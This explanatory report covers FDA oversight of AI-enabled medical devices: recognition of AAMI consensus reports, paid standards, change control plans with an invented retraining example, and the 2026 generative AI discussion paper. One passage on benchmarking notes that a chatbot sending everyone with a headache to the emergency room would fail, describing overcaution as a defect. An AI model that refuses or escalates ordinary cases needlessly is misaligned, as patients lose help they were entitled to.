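The FDA's database does not rank full standards above CRs. AAMI's SW96, a 2023 standard on managing the security risks of medical devices, went through the full procedure with public comment. The FDA lists both SW96 and CR515 as "Complete," and a manufacturer can declare conformity to either. Henry objects that CRs undergo less demanding review and approval, which leaves more room for vague advice and conflicts with other standards. Baird has acknowledged that a CR lacks some of the detail of a standard or TIR, but argued that on a subject like AI "we can't wait."

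The history of the risk guide partly supports each side. When AAMI and BSI put the 2022 report through the longer procedure, they changed almost nothing of substance, so manufacturers who had used the early version lost nothing by doing so. But this was a weak test, because the AAMI committee that voted on the TIR had already approved the CR, and BSI's experts had already reviewed it. When the text reached ISO, a wider group of national bodies reorganized it, softened the passage on autonomy and eventually excluded generative AI. However, the ISO version came four years after the CR, and if the FDA had waited, the guide would have come too late for many devices.

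Early recognition therefore seems reasonable, but it would be more useful if the FDA marked CRs as provisional or set a date to review them. The 2022 report appears to remain on the list even though newer versions exist. A manufacturer that checks only the FDA's database could miss ISO's later work.

When the FDA recognized SW96, it publicly encouraged companies to use the standard, according to AAMI (2023). Its formal notice on CR515 gives only the document's number and title.

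### Guidance that readers have to buy

AAMI, BSI and ISO sell these documents. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for ISO/TS 24971-2. A free preview of the 2023 guide contains the introduction and scope, but readers must pay for the tables of hazards and risk controls. The FDA's guidance and the Good Machine Learning Practice principles are free.

The price is trivial for a large manufacturer, but it matters more to a small company that needs dozens of standards, and to patients or researchers who want to know what a company means when it declares conformity. Hospitals would also have to buy CR515 to judge a supplier's claim to have followed it.

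Neither AAMI nor the FDA seems to have responded to this objection for the AI documents. Standards bodies usually argue that sales pay for the staff and meetings that support the volunteers' work. The FDA can point out that recognized documents are voluntary, so nobody has to buy one to obey the law. That is a good answer if companies can ignore the documents, but it is less convincing if reviewers quote them in deficiency letters, as Henry says they do, because a company would then have to buy the text to understand what the FDA wants.

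## Planned changes, lifecycle guidance and generative AI, 2022 to 2026

On December 29, 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section lets the FDA authorize changes to a device in advance, an idea the agency had raised in 2019. If the FDA has authorized a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for a device, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new 510(k) or, for a high-risk device, a premarket approval supplement. AAMI and BSI had accepted the idea of advance authorization in their 2020 paper but made no recommendation about it, and Congress and the regulators wrote the rules that followed.

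Under section 515C, the FDA may set performance requirements for the changes. It may also require a manufacturer to label the device for safe use as it changes and to send a notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

Congress also required a competitor seeking a 510(k) for a similar product to compare it with the version of the device that the FDA originally reviewed, not a version changed under the plan, according to the U.S. Code. Otherwise the competitor could claim equivalence to software that the FDA had not reviewed.

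### From draft to final guidance

The FDA published a draft of its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2023) on April 3, 2023. That October, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's MHRA agreed on five guiding principles: a plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, based on evidence, transparent, and designed with the device's whole life in mind. The FDA's final guidance (2024) followed on December 4, 2024, with a full title that refers only to AI, where the draft's had referred to AI and machine learning. The law firm Knobbe Martens dates a further edition to August 18, 2025. In the summary of the FDA's 2025 edition, the plan still has the same three parts:

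- **Description of Modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make and the performance it expects from each. This part resembles the Pre-Specifications of 2019.
- **Modification Protocol.** The manufacturer explains how it will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It must set the pass mark for each test in advance. The 2019 equivalent was the Algorithm Change Protocol.
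- **Impact Assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the protocol keeps those risks under control. The 2019 proposal had no separate part for this.

The plan can cover updates that engineers install by hand and updates that the software makes by itself. This gives continuous learning models a legal route to market, though manufacturers still have to predict what the model will learn and plan how to test it. The FDA advises manufacturers to discuss a plan with reviewers before filing, especially for implants and life-supporting devices.

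The FDA also recommends that a device's labeling mention the change plan and warn users that updates may alter the device's performance, inputs or use. Public summaries should describe the planned changes and the tests each one must pass, but leave out trade secrets.

The FDA's definitions and rules for using a plan cite IMDRF, ISO 13485 and an IEEE terminology standard, but no AAMI document. AAMI's risk guide would still be useful for the impact assessment, though manufacturers would have to find their acceptance criteria elsewhere. The FDA wants manufacturers to evaluate a plan within the device's existing risk management framework, which for most companies means ISO 14971, and the AAMI guide applies that standard to machine learning. A company planning to retrain on images from a new scanner could use the guide's hazard tables to consider whether the new labels are right, which patients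 the new images leave out and whether doctors will trust the update too readily.

### An invented example: retraining the X-ray model

Suppose the company with the collapsed-lung tool has an authorized plan for retraining its model. The protocol allows a release only if the lower 95 percent confidence limit for sensitivity is at least 0.88. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the tool finds. The limit allows for luck in the choice of test cases, and a common approximation for it is

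lower limit = p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where *p* is the sensitivity in the test and *n* is the number of patients in the test who have a collapsed lung. The company tests the retrained model on 500 such patients, 60 of whom had their X-ray taken in bed with a portable machine.

| Patients | Cases found | Sensitivity | Lower limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 460 of 500 | 0.92 | about 0.90 | Passes |
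| Portable machine only | 52 of 60 | 0.87 | about 0.78 | Fails |

If the criterion applies only to the total, the company can release the update and record it in its files. If it applies to each subgroup, the company cannot release this version under the plan, even though the overall result is good.

The company can keep selling the current version. The FDA does not treat a decision to skip a planned change as a deviation from the plan. The company can also retrain the model and test it again if its protocol allows this, ideally on new cases, because a model tested repeatedly on the same cases may eventually pass by chance. Releasing the failed version would probably require a new submission. So would releasing it only to hospitals without portable machines, unless the plan already covers such a restriction.

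Releasing the failed version without authorization would deviate from the plan, and the FDA warns that deviations generally make a device "adulterated and misbranded." The agency could then seize the product or go to court to stop sales.

The failed test does not prove that the model is worse on portable images. With only 60 cases, the 95 percent range runs from about 0.78 to 0.95, which includes the overall sensitivity of 0.92. To pass, the model would have to find 57 of the 60. A subgroup with a measured sensitivity of 0.92 would need about 177 cases to clear the limit. Even then, a model whose true sensitivity was 0.92 would pass only about half the time.

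A subgroup rule protects patients whose results an average can hide, but it requires a lot of data. Ten separate subgroups of that size would need almost 1,800 patients with a collapsed lung. The FDA wants an updated device to remain safe and effective "across the intended use populations," but each manufacturer proposes its own criteria. A reviewer must decide whether they are strict enough before any retraining takes place.

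### The draft lifecycle guidance and the FDA at AAMI events

A PCCP covers only the changes a company can foresee. In January 2025, the FDA published broader draft guidance on managing an AI-enabled device from design through use and on what to include in a marketing submission. The draft also covers transparency, bias and monitoring after sale. Eglovitch (2025), in *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*, reported that device makers found the draft too uniform. They argued that the FDA had written it for complex AI and had not addressed simpler systems.

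CDRH director Michelle Tarver gave an update at AAMI's neXus conference in Leesburg, Virginia, on April 17, 2026. MedTech Dive (2026), a trade publication, reported that the center was reviewing comments on the draft and planned to issue a final version, though Tarver gave no date. She said developers must train their models on data that reflect the intended patients and validate them in that population. She warned that a model can hallucinate, treat groups of patients differently or become less accurate over time. She told the audience to look for "some initial thoughts" on generative AI toward the end of the year.

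The lifecycle guidance was still a draft in October. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the FDA had made the final version a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The agency also planned draft guidance on generative AI, the only draft on its priority list. These priorities are goals, not deadlines, and the FDA was taking comments on them until November 30.

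Tarver's official subject at neXus was how regulations and standards work together, according to MLO's *FDA's Dr. Michelle Tarver to deliver keynote speech at AAMI neXus 2026* (2026), and AAMI said other FDA leaders would attend. FDA staff had joined the technical discussions at AAMI's workshops in 2018 and 2019, whereas Tarver was announcing the FDA's own plans. The talk gave AAMI's members early notice of those plans, but no more say in the final guidance than anyone else who had sent comments.

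### The discussion paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published its "initial thoughts" in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions. Like the 2019 paper on software changes, it is not guidance and does not change policy. The FDA also left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorized any device with generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points to a possible exception, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The product uses a large language model under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol.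 That could explain why the department did not count it, though the spokesperson did not discuss the case.

The FDA has given "breakthrough" status, a designation for promising devices, to upcoming tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, made by Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary. It has also admitted some generative products to a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect data from real use without first obtaining authorization.

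#### Two axes of risk

The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts, and the other how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of activity:

1. The function gives information without directing anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
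2. It directs a person toward an action, such as going to an emergency room.
3. It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts autonomously.

The consequences range from limited to severe. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries low risk, while advice on adjusting insulin carries high risk, although both only provide information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection carries less risk than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. A manufacturer could not lower a device's risk rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to a clear instruction. The FDA would also review whole conversations, because a chatbot can begin with general information and end up directing treatment.

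Lenz compares this with ISO 14971, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. More autonomy means less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to reach the patient. The comparison is useful but rough, because probability also depends on how often the model is wrong and whether the supervising clinician really checks its output. For this reason, AAMI's risk guide treats overtrust as a hazard. A supervised device may be little safer than an autonomous one if doctors approve its alerts without reading them.

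#### Testing a device somewhat like a doctor

For ordinary software, a manufacturer can test a representative sample of inputs and check the outputs. The FDA doubts that this will work for generative AI, because the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

The number of possible conversations is only part of the difficulty, since a sample of 1,000 people can describe a country about as well as a town. Before launch, nobody knows what a representative set of conversations looks like, and the same question can produce different answers. Rare errors are also easy to miss. If a company tests 3,000 typical conversations and finds no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 dangerous answers in a year with a million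 conversations.

The FDA's alternative is a "competency-based approach," loosely modeled on how the medical profession examines and licenses doctors. The first of its two stages, benchmarking, uses standard tests outside the clinic and can focus on rare but dangerous situations. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups.

| Group | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies; staying within the device's purpose; admitting uncertainty |
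| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering information; calculations such as doses; clear communication |
| Generalizability | Consistent answers when the wording changes; performance in different groups of patients |
| Agentic behavior | Planning safely, noticing tool errors and asking a human before irreversible steps |

Too much caution would also count against a device. For example, a chatbot would fail on escalation if it sent everyone with a headache to the emergency room, even though it would never miss a stroke.

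In the second stage, clinical confirmation, the manufacturer would check how the device performs with real users and patients. It might run the device on old patient records, or alongside normal care without showing doctors the results. It could also use actors trained to play patients, ask clinicians to judge real cases, or run a prospective study, which the FDA would not always require. In both stages, the FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model it is built on.

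The FDA still has to choose a standard for comparison. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency could use either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician in practice. The panel would probably be the harder test, because its members can correct one another's mistakes. A device could match the median clinician and still make errors that a panel would catch.

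Lenz objects that the FDA does not explain how to write requirements for outputs that vary, even though companies normally derive their pass marks from a device's written requirements. She also finds that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do.

#### Monitoring, and models that someone else changes

Accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward may be the proposal with the largest practical effect. A manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review samples of real outputs and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, which sells help with such work, strongly favors the exchange because a study before launch tests only one version of the model, whereas monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. But monitoring finds some of these failures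 only after they have reached patients. Lenz notes that CDRH has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but, in her firm's experience, has been reluctant to make it.

Many manufacturers will build on a foundation model from another company, which may update it without asking them. A PCCP is less useful in these cases because the manufacturer cannot easily describe and plan a change that its supplier controls. The FDA suggests a voluntary master file, in which the supplier would confidentially give the agency details such as the model's design, training data and update policy. The lawyer Brigid Bondoc told MedTech Dive that drug regulation has a similar arrangement for the makers of gel capsules. But model developers have little incentive to disclose these details, and the FDA asks what would persuade them to take part.

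### The responses, and AAMI's position

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by late 2026, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) describes responses from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

One dispute is about who is responsible for a device once it is in use. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance. The groups argue that these companies are best able to evaluate their own products. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, took a middle position, telling MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, which they do not always do, and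 that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

When the FDA asked earlier about AI devices in general, it received more than 100 responses. MedTech Dive found that patients called for stronger reporting after sale, while device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules. If the proposed exchange gives companies earlier access to the market but the FDA cannot require more monitoring, patients bear the extra uncertainty and get little in return. Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal authority, in which case Congress might have to act again, as it did for PCCPs.

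Stakeholders also disagree about how much needs to change. After an FDA advisory meeting on generative AI in November 2024, the device lobby AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market, according to Al-Faruque's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (2025). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks the FDA to refine them and to exclude software that does not legally count as a device.

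Some patient advocates want more oversight. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted it for chatbots and AI companions even if their makers do not market them for health. Owens considers general-purpose chatbots among the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. The discussion paper would do little about them because the FDA regulates medical devices, not generative AI as such, and these chatbots are currently outside its remit.

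It is unclear whether AAMI sent a comment. Its AI committee does not appear to have announced any work on generative AI by December 2026, and the 2026 ISO document that grew out of AAMI's risk guide excludes devices that use it. The FDA's proposal would still need the detailed agreement that standards committees produce. Innolitics reports that the agency is interested in benchmarks that many manufacturers could share, but worries that public ones may leak into training data, become too easy or fail to represent real patients. Somebody would have to write and regularly replace these benchmarks, and AAMI's normal three-year review of a technical report would probably be too slow for that.
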